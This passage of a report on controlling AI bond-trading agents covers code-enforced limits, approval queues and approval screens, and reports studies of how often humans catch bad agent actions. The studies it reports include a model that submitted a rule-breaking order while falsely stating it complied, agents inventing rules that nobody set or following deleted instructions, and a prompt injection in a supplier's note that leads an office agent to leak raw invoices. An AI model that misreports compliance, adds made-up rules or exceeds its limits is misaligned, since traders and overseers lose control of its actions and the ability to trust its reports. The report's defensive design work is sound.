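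But Gong and colleagues did not use a live language model. They wrote the attacks, the baselines and the winning design, so the score of zero shows that the mechanism works as they designed it to. A baseline that also checked the policy's version would have scored better. They did not test attacks on the checking code itself, stolen keys or many simultaneous orders. Their design would not prevent the $37,500 loss unless somebody had included a tolerance or one of the other protective fields. An order at 102 with a floor of 100 would get its token, because the code enforces whatever policy it is given.

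### Orders from models that know the rules

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often live models propose orders that break stated rules in simulated share trading. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The prompt gave it the trading rules, prices and its holdings, and it replied with an order, its reasoning and a statement about compliance. Code then checked the order without regard to the explanation.

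In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro was subject to a rule that prohibited trades at prices more than 10% away from the previous day's close. The model wrote that the share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then submitted an order to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the code rejected it.

Newer models also submitted orders that broke the rules. The code rejected an average of 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3, with each test setting weighted equally. All of Fable's rejections and most of Astra's and Kimi's involved a trading rule, while others had ordinary causes such as a lack of cash.

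These rates probably overstate how often a model would break limits in a quiet market, since Luo and colleagues added price jumps of 15% on two of the ten days. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking the models, because Astra sent no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of those counts as a rejection rate of zero. Still, a desk that relied on a prompt to enforce its limits would need a failure rate far below one in ten before it let the agent trade $5 million at a time.

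The wording of the task may also affect how often an agent's orders are rejected. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive persona and 3.2% with a conservative one. Kimi's rates were 28.8% and 9.0%. The price paths differed between these groups, so part of the gap could be chance, but all three models had higher rejection rates with the aggressive persona. A trader who tells an agent to be more aggressive may get more orders that break the rules as well as more trades.

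The DeepSeek order also broke a rule that the model could not have checked, because the prompt omitted the purchase date. The model had bought 100 of the 900 shares that day and could not resell them until the next day. A bond agent has the same problem if it doesn't know that a colleague has already used part of the firm's limit for the bond's issuer. The code that checks the order needs the firm's current positions, even if the agent never sees them.

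### What limits cost in lost trades

Limits in code can stop legitimate trades as well as bad ones. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a simulated order book. The models had ordinary tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or making a market by offering to buy and sell at the same time. Every minute for 12 minutes, they received the book, their fills and the reasons for any rejected orders.

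All the suspicious trades in the study were self-matches, in which a model's new order traded with its own earlier one. Firms want to avoid these because they create trading volume without any change of ownership. Without limits, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. The number fell to zero when the code rejected any order that would trade with one of the model's own, since that check makes self-matches impossible.

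The full set of limits also cut the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a separate rule against quoting at more than two prices on one side, 16 would have matched Sonnet's own orders, and 9 exceeded the cap on total size. The self-match check, which prevented the observed problem, was therefore probably responsible for a small part of the reduction. A desk that logs which limit blocked each order can loosen the limits that most reduce trading while keeping the useful ones.

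A one-sentence reminder about conduct also reduced self-matching by Sonnet, from 10 of 30 sessions to 2 of 30, with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku seldom matched its own orders even without the reminder, and adding it reduced its trading by 2.8 lots per session, about a fifth, with no detectable benefit. Reminders are easy to add, but their effects depend on the model, so a desk would have to test them again whenever the model changes.

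The 15% figure does not carry over to bonds, because an agent that sends RFQs leaves no orders in a public book for its next order to hit and has no reason to quote at several prices. The buying task is closer to the telecom order. In the buying task, neither model made a suspicious trade, and the cap on total size lowered the share of the order that Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points. But that task used a book that refills constantly, while a bond buyer who misses an offer may wait days for another.

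### Whether agents follow their users' settings

The best production evidence on trader-set limits comes from crypto trading. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of trading agents that their own lab, DX Research Group, built and ran. In the memecoin fleet, 3,505 users funded agents with real ether, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days. The futures fleet had 500 to 600 agents over the summer, mostly trading at live prices with pretend money. Users of both fleets set five sliders, including ones for trading frequency, risk and trade size, and could add instructions in plain language.

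The fleets handled conflicts between the sliders and the written instructions in opposite ways. In the memecoin fleet, the sliders usually took precedence. When users chose the lowest activity setting but wrote insistent instructions to trade, their agents traded in 3.95% of decisions, compared with 1.51% without such instructions. The text clearly had some effect, but agents at the highest setting traded in 16.8% of decisions. In the futures fleet, the text often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more than their users had set. Both fleets had the same five sliders, so the difference came from how the developers combined them with the text, the model and the rest of the system. A trader can't tell from the screen whether the slider or the text will take precedence.

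Barton, Constantakis and colleagues' earlier paper on the memecoin fleet, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), explains which settings limited the agents. Code enforced a maximum trade size, a limit on how far the price could slip and a list of permitted tokens. The agent also could not withdraw money or change its own settings. The slider settings went into the prompt, where they could only influence the model.

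The trade-size setting had a strong effect on how much the agents spent. Agents on the lowest setting spent about 2% of their available ether at a time, and those on the highest spent about 95%. This is a good reason to use prompts to express preferences. But these figures are averages over hundreds of thousands of actions, and they don't show how far individual trades departed from the setting, which matters to a desk that wants to avoid one bad $5 million order.

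The developers revised the prompts 24 times before launch to get them to work that well. In tests, the model often turned loose guidance into a fixed rule. It treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target, and some agents kept trading to get back to exactly a third. When the developers added minimum rates for doing nothing, the most active setting traded less than the middle one. At one stage, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules the model had made up. The developers reduced this to 3% by removing legal-sounding language and telling the model that its past decisions were not precedents.

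The telecom instruction has the same weakness. "Up to $5 million" is a ceiling, but a model that treats it as a target may keep requesting quotes until it has spent the full amount, even if only $2 million is available at a good price. A size limit in code would not prevent this. The trader would need a separate field for the minimum or preferred trade size, or a cap on the number of RFQs.

Agents can also follow a setting too rigidly. In the futures fleet, each extra level on the risk slider added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage, the size of its position relative to the money behind it. But the agents did not reduce leverage in riskier markets. Median leverage was five times in both the calmest sixth of the market and the most volatile sixth, where prices moved nearly six times as much. The typical loss on a position was about 0.1% in the calmest sixth and 1% in the most volatile. The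 spread floor of 100 in the telecom example has a similar problem, because the agent keeps applying it after the market conditions that justified it have changed.

Deleting an instruction may not stop an agent from following it. Barton and colleagues found an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later. The code that releases trades should therefore enforce the expiry for a bond order. If the expiry exists only in the text the agent reads, an old instruction can survive in the agent's notes.

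The lab also tried requiring the futures agents to calculate and state, before trading, how far the price could move until the exchange would force the position closed. They did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes. The exchange forced 5.8% of positions with the calculation closed, compared with 1.2% of those without it, probably because agents that made the calculation were already planning aggressive trades. Barton and colleagues conclude that developers should change the mechanism that places the order instead of adding stronger wording.

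These findings come from the company that ran the agents, though the results are unflattering. The futures fleet lost money, and the lab retracted three of its earlier claims. Crypto agents trade small amounts many times a day at public prices. A bond agent might trade twice a week, so its desk would take much longer to discover that a setting did not work as expected.

Limits enforced in code can fail too. Barton and colleagues estimate that attaching automatic exits to each new futures position, at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. But in one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions opened without their exits because the system had hit a quota and did not try again. Their remedy is a single operation that either opens the position and sets its exits or does neither. For the telecom order, this means the program sends no RFQ and returns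 the order to the trader if the reference price or the day's running total is unavailable.

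## Human approval before a trade

Some orders need a person's approval even after they pass every automated check. The software puts each of these orders in a queue, shows it to an approver and waits for an answer before acting on it. The timing matters because a trader who first sees an order after four dealers have priced it can still refuse the trade, but the dealers already know about the order.

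### What a click authorizes

AllPath, a personal agent that has traded US shares and options with pretend money at live prices since August 2026, is one of the few trading agents with a published approval queue. Zhang (2026) explains in *AllPath* that when a trading rule fires, the software can notify the owner, queue an order for approval or execute the order within fixed limits, depending on what the owner has chosen. If the order needs approval, the software stores the price at that moment, the text of the rule and the intended trade, so the approver can later compare the proposal with the market.

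An approval has to cover specific terms. Suppose the trader approves buying $5 million of the telecom bond from one dealer at a spread of 104 basis points, and the offer disappears. The agent might then accept 103 from another dealer or send a new RFQ, but the trader approved neither. A clearer approval would read "104, or anything down to 102, from any of these four dealers, until 10:20". Code can then enforce those terms with a signed token like the kind Gong and colleagues proposed.

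If nobody answers, the order should lapse. A system that goes ahead without an answer is executing automatically after a delay. AllPath sends its owner approval links that work once and expire after 24 hours. If an order fails after the owner uses a link, the owner has to approve it again. This is a small nuisance, but it prevents a second purchase when the first one went through and only the confirmation was lost.

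Twenty-four hours is too long for a bond order to wait for approval. On Tuesday morning, a trader could approve a purchase that made sense at Monday's spread. Permission to send an RFQ could reasonably last 15 minutes, and permission to accept a quote must end when the quote expires.

The queue also needs a rule for competing proposals. When someone revises a strategy through AllPath's chat, the software cancels the link to any older draft still waiting. Without a similar rule, an agent could propose buying $5 million of a bond at 104, then replace that with a proposal for $3 million at 106 after the market moved, and a trader who approved both would own $8 million.

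### Approval before and after the RFQ

A desk can ask for a person's decision at four points in the telecom order.

| When the person decides | What the person can judge | What dealers already know | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| When creating the agent | The general conditions | Nothing | Every individual trade |
| When the ticket is ready | Bond, direction and size | Nothing | Dealers and price |
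| Just before the RFQ | The ticket, the dealers and the worst acceptable spread | Nothing | The exact price |
| Just before accepting a quote | The actual offers | Bond, direction, size and usually the client's name | Nothing |

In LTX's demonstration, the agent can stop at the second point and wait for the trader. LTX's staff also promise human approval for "key decisions", but they don't say whether sending an RFQ is one.

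Some users of rules-based execution already approve orders early and leave the price to software. A trader at a large Asian investment manager told Risk.net, in *OTC trading platform of the year*, that once an order was released from the firm's order management system, Tradeweb's AiEX executed it without further action. The firm caps these orders at $10,000 of exposure per basis point. The telecom order, at $3,750, is well below that cap, which would allow about $13 million of the same bond.

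Approval just before acceptance is attractive because the trader sees real prices only then. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the RFQ as in effect a sealed-bid auction, and by the time the trader sees those prices, the bidders have learned of the order. Barnes, in *Measuring implicit costs and market impact in credit trading*, counts such leakage as an implicit cost of trading.

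### How much an RFQ gives away

*Competition and Information Leakage* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2024) models how an additional dealer can both help and hurt the client. The dealer makes the bidding more competitive and may happen to want the other side of the trade. It may also lose the auction and then front-run the client, meaning that it trades ahead of an order it knows is coming. In the model, the client does best to hide whether it is buying or selling. Tradeweb's request-for-market protocol is designed for this and has the client ask each dealer for both a bid and an offer. With the telecom order, though, if the agent asks a dealer for both prices minutes after that dealer advertised the bond for sale, the dealer will probably guess that the client wants to buy.

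Traders have long behaved as if leakage matters. *Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2012) examined 1.8 million US investment-grade trades from January 2010 to April 2011. MarketAxess's electronic auctions handled 26% of trades between $100,000 and $1 million, but under 4% of trades above $5 million. The smaller trades cost about 9 basis points of the bond's price on MarketAxess and 32 elsewhere. Investors with large orders mostly preferred to call one dealer, and the paper concluded that these investors were weighing leakage against the effort of searching. Large corporate bond dealers also tend to trade with each other through brokers to limit leakage, according to *Information Friction in OTC Interdealer Markets* (Gardner and Huh, 2024).

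But investors may have reasons other than front-running to avoid asking many dealers for quotes. In *Swap trading after Dodd-Frank*, Riggs, Onur and colleagues (2020) studied index credit default swaps, which insure against default by a group of companies. Customers who requested quotes contacted about four dealers on average, and about half a dealer fewer when the order was $22 million larger. Riggs and colleagues attribute this partly to the winner's curse. A dealer that beats many rivals learns that none of them wanted the trade at that price, so it expects trouble passing the position on.

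The most direct evidence on corporate bonds is reassuring, because dealers' quotes did not systematically get worse when clients asked again for the same bond and size. *Sequential Search for Corporate Bonds* (Kargar, Lester and colleagues, 2025) followed clients' repeated requests on MarketAxess from 2017 to early 2021. About 30% of requests ended without a trade. Clients who had rejected the first set of quotes completed the trade at a later request about 40% of the time, at a price about 0.1% better than the best original offer, which would be a gain of about $5,000 on $5 million.

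That result weakens the case against late approval for ordinary orders, but it covers only requests that clients chose to send. Clients used the venue mostly for smaller trades, and one who feared leakage on a block could have phoned a dealer instead. They also refused quotes because of the price. Dealers may respond differently to an agent whose owner refuses most of its RFQs because the agent should never have sent them.

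At the other extreme, Eckett reports in *BlackRock: 'Information leakage' impacts best execution when trading ETFs in Europe* that a client sent several firms a request to buy €78 million of a fund that holds bank shares. The execution cost 0.73%, or about €570,000, which BlackRock blamed on information leakage. The same percentage of the telecom order would be $36,500. But this was a single, much larger trade in an equity fund, and some of the cost would have arisen without a leak.

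The harm to a $5 million bond order is probably well below that figure, but it doesn't have to be large to justify asking the trader for approval before sending the RFQ. If one refused RFQ in twenty makes the bond two basis points more expensive when the trader returns to the market, the average cost is $375 per refusal, much more than the cost of a minute of the trader's attention beforehand.

### Approving a quote before it expires

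Two time limits matter in an RFQ. The first is how long dealers have to answer. On MarketAxess the client sets this limit, usually between 5 and 20 minutes, according to Kargar and colleagues. The second is how long the winning offer then stays open. Riggs and colleagues found that on the swap venues Bloomberg and Tradeweb ran in 2016, firm quotes generally had a 30-second countdown. Some quotes were only indicative, so the dealer could still reject the trade after the client accepted the quote. A desk should get the equivalent times for corporate bonds from its venue and dealers before it designs an approval step around them.

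Approval of the telecom order has to be planned in advance because the dealer's quote lasts only 30 seconds. Suppose the agent sends the RFQ at 10:00 and the auction ends at 10:10 with a best offer of 104. If the trader reads the alert and approves the trade at 10:12, the trade does not execute, because the quote expired 90 seconds earlier. The dealer may renew the offer at 104 or may reply with 103, which would cost the buyer an extra $3,750.

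The market usually moves little in two minutes. The table assumes an eight-hour trading day and spreads that move randomly. The standard deviation of those moves is 3 basis points a day in a calm market and 15 in a turbulent one. The figures show a typical move on the $5 million order, which could help or hurt the buyer.

| Delay | Calm market | Turbulent market |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $360 | $1,800 |
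| 2 minutes | $730 | $3,600 |
| 20 minutes | $2,300 | $11,500 |
| 2 hours | $5,600 | $28,000 |

In a calm market, the main loss from a two-minute delay is the dealer's commitment to its quoted price. A dealer that knows the client wants the bond has little reason to renew its best price, and worsening the offer by half a basis point costs the client $1,875. Sending a new RFQ restores competition but discloses the order again. It may also take time to complete the purchase. Kargar and colleagues estimate about two days for a fairly liquid purchase after a first request fails, partly because clients choose to wait for better offers.

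The longer delays in the table are realistic for an approver who has other work. In AllPath, approvals of trades in volatile shares took roughly 20 to 120 minutes, and some trades happened at prices that no longer met the rule that triggered them. The agent noted for itself that misses of about 1% are acceptable. On the telecom bond, 1% is $50,000, or 13 basis points of spread.

Approvals also take up the trader's time. In two hours, a trader can review 80 proposals at 90 seconds each or 360 at 20 seconds each, but 20 seconds is barely enough to read the figures, let alone look for news about the company. LTX's pool covers about 10,000 bonds, so a condition that 1% of them meet would produce 100 proposals, which would take two and a half hours to review at 90 seconds each. The trader could narrow the condition or have the agent rank the proposals and submit only the best ten.

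For most orders, it is sensible for the trader to approve the RFQ together with a range of acceptable results. The trader might allow the agent to ask four named dealers for $5 million and take the best offer if at least three answer, the spread is 102 or wider, and it is no more than 3 basis points tighter than the reference price. Code can apply these conditions within a second of the auction's end, but the trader gives up the chance to notice something odd about the quotes. An offer at 125 when the others are near 104 might be a bargain, a typing error or a sign that one dealer has read bad news before the others. The code can accept ordinary results and send outliers to the trader, though some of those quotes may expire before the trader responds.

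Larger orders may justify a second decision on the price. The trader can prepare for it during the auction by spending ten minutes studying the bond, the position and the news while dealers work out their quotes, so that only the prices are new at the end. The agent should therefore check that the trader is available before it sends the RFQ, and space out multiple RFQs so that their quotes don't all arrive within the same half minute.

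### An approval screen for a bond

AllPath's approval card for shares helps an approver spot a bad order by showing how the price has changed since the order was proposed. In Zhang's example, a rule proposes buying $2,000 of AMD shares when the price falls below $155. The price was $154.62 when the rule fired, but it has risen to $164.15 by the time the owner opens the card. The card shows both prices and the 6.2% rise, so the owner can see that the price no longer meets the rule's condition. This would be easy to miss on a screen that showed only the rule and the original price.

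Bonds need different numbers because they rarely have a live price to compare with the old one. The invented values below show how the features could apply to the telecom order just before acceptance.

| AllPath | Bond equivalent | Telecom order |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the rule fired | Spread when the condition came true, with its source | 104, from one dealer's axe at 9:40 |
| Price now | Best offer beside the reference price | 102, against a reference of 103 |
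| Move since the rule fired | Change in basis points and dollars | 2 tighter, or $7,500 worse |
| Whether the market is open | Number of quotes and time left | Three of four dealers, 22 seconds |
| Estimated number of shares | Position after the trade | $12 million, with an issuer limit of $15 million |
| Warning that the strategy file has changed | Warning that the parameters have changed | Floor raised from 100 to 103 at 9:55 |
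| None | Age of the last trade in the bond | Three days |

The approval screen should show how long ago the bond last traded, because a reference price can look current even when there has been no recent trade. Kargar and colleagues note that MarketAxess updates its reference price every 15 to 60 seconds. If a person approves the trade before the request for quotes (RFQ) is sent, the screen would show the chosen dealers and the worst acceptable spread instead of the quotes.

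The telecom order in the table should not go ahead, because somebody raised the floor to 103 after the agent proposed it and the best offer is 102. If a strategy file changes after the agent proposes a revision to it, AllPath warns the owner and blocks the revision, even if the owner approves it. A bond system should do the same for orders and make the agent start again from the current parameters. Otherwise, the protection depends on the trader noticing one warning among seven figures with 22 seconds left.

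Citigroup's trading error in May 2022 shows how a screen can mislead someone who is checking it. According to Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a trader typed a dollar amount into the field for the number of units and created a $444 billion order, about 7,600 times the intended size. The software displayed hundreds of warnings in one scrolling window, and a single click dismissed them all. The trader then checked another field that should have shown the order's true value. Because its price feed was unavailable, the software multiplied the number of units by minus one, so the field showed the dollar amount the trader had intended, with a minus sign. Automatic blocks stopped most of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares traded.

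A bond screen can easily avoid both problems. If the reference price is missing, the screen should leave the field blank and disable the approve button. A serious warning, such as one about a position above the issuer limit, should appear next to the number that caused it and require its own response. Minor warnings should appear elsewhere, because a trader who has to dismiss five of them on every order will soon stop reading warnings.

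The screen should also group related orders. Tradeweb's *Multi-Client Net Spotting* explains that buying a corporate bond on spread involves selling a Treasury to offset the interest rate risk. If the approver releases the telecom purchase but overlooks the Treasury sale, the portfolio is left with that risk. The prices of the two legs can also move separately during a delay. The approver should therefore agree to a spread and release both legs with one click. Linklaters found a similar expectation in the fines over Citigroup's error, that monitoring systems should link related orders so staff don't release some and hold others.

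Finally, the agent must have no way to approve its own orders. AllPath's chat agent can propose orders but has no tool for approving them, and it can't change a strategy's setting from approval to automatic execution. The system stores only a hash, or scrambled version, of each approval link, so someone who reads the database can't recover a working link. An agent could still approve its own orders if it could read the trader's email and open the link there. A bond desk that lets its agent summarize the trader's inbox should require a separate login for approvals.

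### The trader or a second person

The trader who built the agent is usually the best judge of whether a proposal matches the plan. A colleague who sees only an order for $5 million of a telecom bond may not know that the fund is about to receive a large deposit, or that the portfolio manager has changed their mind. But the builder may have misunderstood the plan when writing the agent's instructions, and would then tend to miss the same mistake in its proposals. The builder could also act in bad faith, for example by writing a preference for one dealer into the agent and then approving every order it produces.

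Firms deal with these problems through separation of duties, in which different people control different steps. Linklaters concludes from the fines two UK regulators imposed on Citigroup that trading staff should not relax limits or blocks without authorization from the independent risk or compliance function, and that ideally the software should prevent them from doing so. Switching a bond agent from human approval to automatic execution relaxes a control in this sense, as does adding a dealer to its list or raising its daily cap. These changes are infrequent and nobody has to make them within 30 seconds, so a second person has time to review them properly.

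Requiring two people to approve every trade would double the reading time and make it harder to accept a quote before it expires. A firm could instead require a second approval only for trades above a certain size, say $5 million, and get it before the RFQ goes out.

The second approval also protects less than it appears to if both approvers look at the same screen. Suppose each approver misses 20% of bad orders. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4%. But if a wrong reference price fools both of them on 10% of bad orders, both miss about 11%, even though each still misses 20% individually. Showing the second approver a reference price from a different supplier would help more than showing them the same screen.

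## Evidence on whether approvers catch bad trades

A literature search in 2026 found no published measurement of how often traders catch bad bond orders that an AI agent proposes. Zhang knows of no earlier account of a live trading agent, in any market, that ran both with and without human approval. The closest evidence comes from one trader's error when trading shares, one person's experience with AllPath, and experiments in which people reviewed a machine's work in coding, office tasks and medicine. This evidence gives a fairly good idea of when approvers fail, but it doesn't give a catch rate for the telecom order, meaning the share of bad proposals that the approver would refuse.

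### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader typed a dollar amount into the wrong field. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares, and the mistaken basket contained 349 orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's London subsidiary about £62 million in total. The case involved shares and no AI agent, but few others show in such detail how each control affected a bad order.

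The pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken about 40 screens. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without scrolling down. One soft warning concerned the value of the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the system lacked market data.

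A second pop-up did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" even though this was nearly 3,400 times the intended amount.

| Control | Type | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million for the whole basket | Soft | Warned without a figure; the trader overrode it |
| $50 million, or 30% of a day's usual trading, for each share | Soft | Produced most of the 711 warnings; the trader overrode them |
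| $2 billion, or 200 million shares, for each share | Hard | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | A person's click | Showed $196 billion; the trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Automatic | Refused 7 orders worth $7 billion, leaving $189 billion |
| Checks on live orders | Automatic | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade |
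| Limit for the whole basket | Hard | Did not exist on this desk |

The soft limits and the confirmation stopped nothing. The hard limits cancelled 56% of the basket by value, but they applied to each share separately, so 291 orders below the limits went through. A hard limit on the whole basket would have cancelled everything, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

Within two weeks, the bank gave the London desk a basket limit of $4 billion and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so stopping an order with one extra zero still depends mostly on the soft limits and the trader's attention. A bond desk that seldom trades more than $5 million at a time can set its hard limit much closer to its normal order size.

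Citigroup also had time to limit the damage, because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. The trader noticed a strange position in a risk system at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after releasing them. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the bank lost $48 million. The staff who monitored trading did not find the error. One desk was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. A bond desk would not have time to cancel, because accepting a quote completes the whole $5 million purchase at once.

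### AllPath with and without approval

Regulators investigate failures, so the Citigroup case doesn't show how often traders stop a bad order at the same point. The record for AllPath, the personal agent with the approval queue, also includes ordinary decisions. Zhang covers seven and a half weeks in which AllPath traded with pretend money and managed a ledger that mirrored its operator's real holdings. The only operator was the paper's first author.

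Each night, the agent reviewed the day and could propose changes to its own trading rules. From 11 to 27 August 2026, these changes needed the operator's approval. The agent proposed six, and the operator approved four and vetoed two. The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes, and the slowest took more than three days because of a weekend.

Both vetoed proposals were to buy chip shares near the market price after it had risen too high for the planned purchases. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. The proposals had passed every check in code, so only a person with a different view of the market could have stopped them. Zhang does not report whether the purchases would have made money, so the vetoes show that the operator disagreed with the agent, but not whether the operator was right.

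From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the nightly changes took effect without approval, usually within two minutes. The agent made 56 changes, and the code checks rejected none. The checks verified that a change applied to the current version of a strategy and did not give the agent more authority, but they were not designed to assess whether the new rule was a good idea.

The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent added during this period, after a median of eight days. Four of those removals probably reflect a single judgment, because the agent had added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies on one night and the operator removed all four on one day. Zhang also cautions that a removal does not prove the rule was wrong, since the operator may have reorganized a strategy for other reasons. Still, the operator evidently had objections, and an approval step would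 have given an earlier chance to raise them. An eight-day delay may do no harm if the rule has not yet triggered a trade, but removing the rule does not undo a bond purchase that the agent has already made.

Changes that the operator discussed with the agent in chat still needed approval, and the operator approved 53 of the 54 that reached a decision. The operator also approved 11 of 12 share orders. Including the six nightly proposals, the operator approved 68 of 72, or 94%. This rate is hard to interpret because some of the chat proposals, including the removals, were for changes the operator already wanted.

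The agent's first nightly proposal, which the operator approved, corrected an error that had disabled a risk limit. A strategy for Nvidia shares allowed further purchases while the position was below "12", meaning 12% of the portfolio, but the system stored percentages as fractions, with 20% as 0.2. Any possible position was below 12, so the limit had no effect. A bond rule could fail in the same way. If a trader enters a floor of 1.00, meaning one percentage point, and the software reads it as basis points, every offer wider than one basis point passes.

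An approval queue would have missed some of AllPath's worst problems, because they produced no proposal to review. Four strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, so the system did not monitor them or activate their stop-losses, the rules that sell a holding after its price falls. Every screen showed the strategies as normal. In another case, the broker's replies contained no order number, and the software recorded orders that did not exist. The operator found both problems by hand. If an agent proposes nothing for a week, a bond desk should therefore check whether the market offered no suitable bond or the agent stopped monitoring it.

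Zhang does not claim that either way of running AllPath was safer. The market changed between the two periods, the agent could not lose real money, and the operator had helped build the system and so knew it unusually well. A trader approving trades from a vendor's agent would know much less about how that agent fails.

### Approval rates and automation bias

A high approval rate is not enough to show automation bias, though it is often taken as a sign of it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when other information contradicts it. The best published approval rates come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. That rate could reflect excellent or terrible review. If 3% of the commands were bad, users would have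 caught all of them by refusing exactly those, but only 3% of them by refusing commands at random.

Researchers have to plant errors to find out whether approvers catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with an AI agent in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

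An automated check, which used a model to review each command, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. Human review adds little when people miss the same errors as the software that screens first. Here, adding all the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

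Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a trader with $5 million at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the automated check blocked safe commands by mistake in this experiment. Even so, a trader who approves dozens of similar bond tickets a day is in much the same position as the testers, and a catch rate that falls with repetition should worry any desk that plans to rely on approval.

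People also avoid the requests altogether. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this kind of behavior to approval fatigue. Bond traders could similarly widen an agent's parameters until it no longer requested approval.

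Claude Code's users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. Not all of those plans were necessarily bad, since a user may reject a plan to refine it. A plan is a larger decision that comes up less often, and it gives the user something to disagree with. On a bond desk, approving ten carefully chosen orders may work better than approving every step of a hundred orders.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment on automation bias, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and on those the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

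Other experts have resisted bad advice much better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in only about 7% of cases, and AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there were too few cases to detect a modest effect. Time pressure may, however, have made the resulting errors worse. The pathologists were reluctant to abandon their initial assessments, whether the AI was right or wrong.

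Such reluctance can also lead people to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the public, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

The closest recent experiment in finance is *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked 400 South Korean employees to allocate a hypothetical pension balance and then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Most participants moved toward the advice, but only about halfway. A trader who approves or refuses an order usually can't compromise like this. If the approval screen allowed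 a smaller size or a wider spread, the trader could act on a partial doubt.

The pathologists and the pension savers had their own views before they saw the advice, which may explain some of their independence. An approver usually sees the agent's proposal first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's proposal. For the telecom order, the trader could type in their estimate of the bond's fair spread before the screen shows the agent's proposed floor. A trader who typed 112 would be much more likely to question a floor of 100. Entering an estimate would take only a few seconds, but nobody has tested this step on bond orders.

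The effort required to refuse a trade also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A desk therefore encourages approval if it lets traders approve with one click but makes them write a paragraph to refuse. It could instead ask for reasons in both cases, or let traders refuse immediately and explain later.

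### When review works better

Showing better evidence on the approval screen seems to help approvers catch bad actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed in office work. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but a malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the approver can spot the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier steps and the user's restriction.

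Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the approver saw | Harmful actions refused | Legitimate actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
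| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Every fact on the last screen was also in the log, and the screen's apparent advantage of eight percentage points could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and faced no consequences for their decisions. Half of the proposals were harmful, far more than a trader should see, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Even with the best screen, they approved about one harmful action in four.

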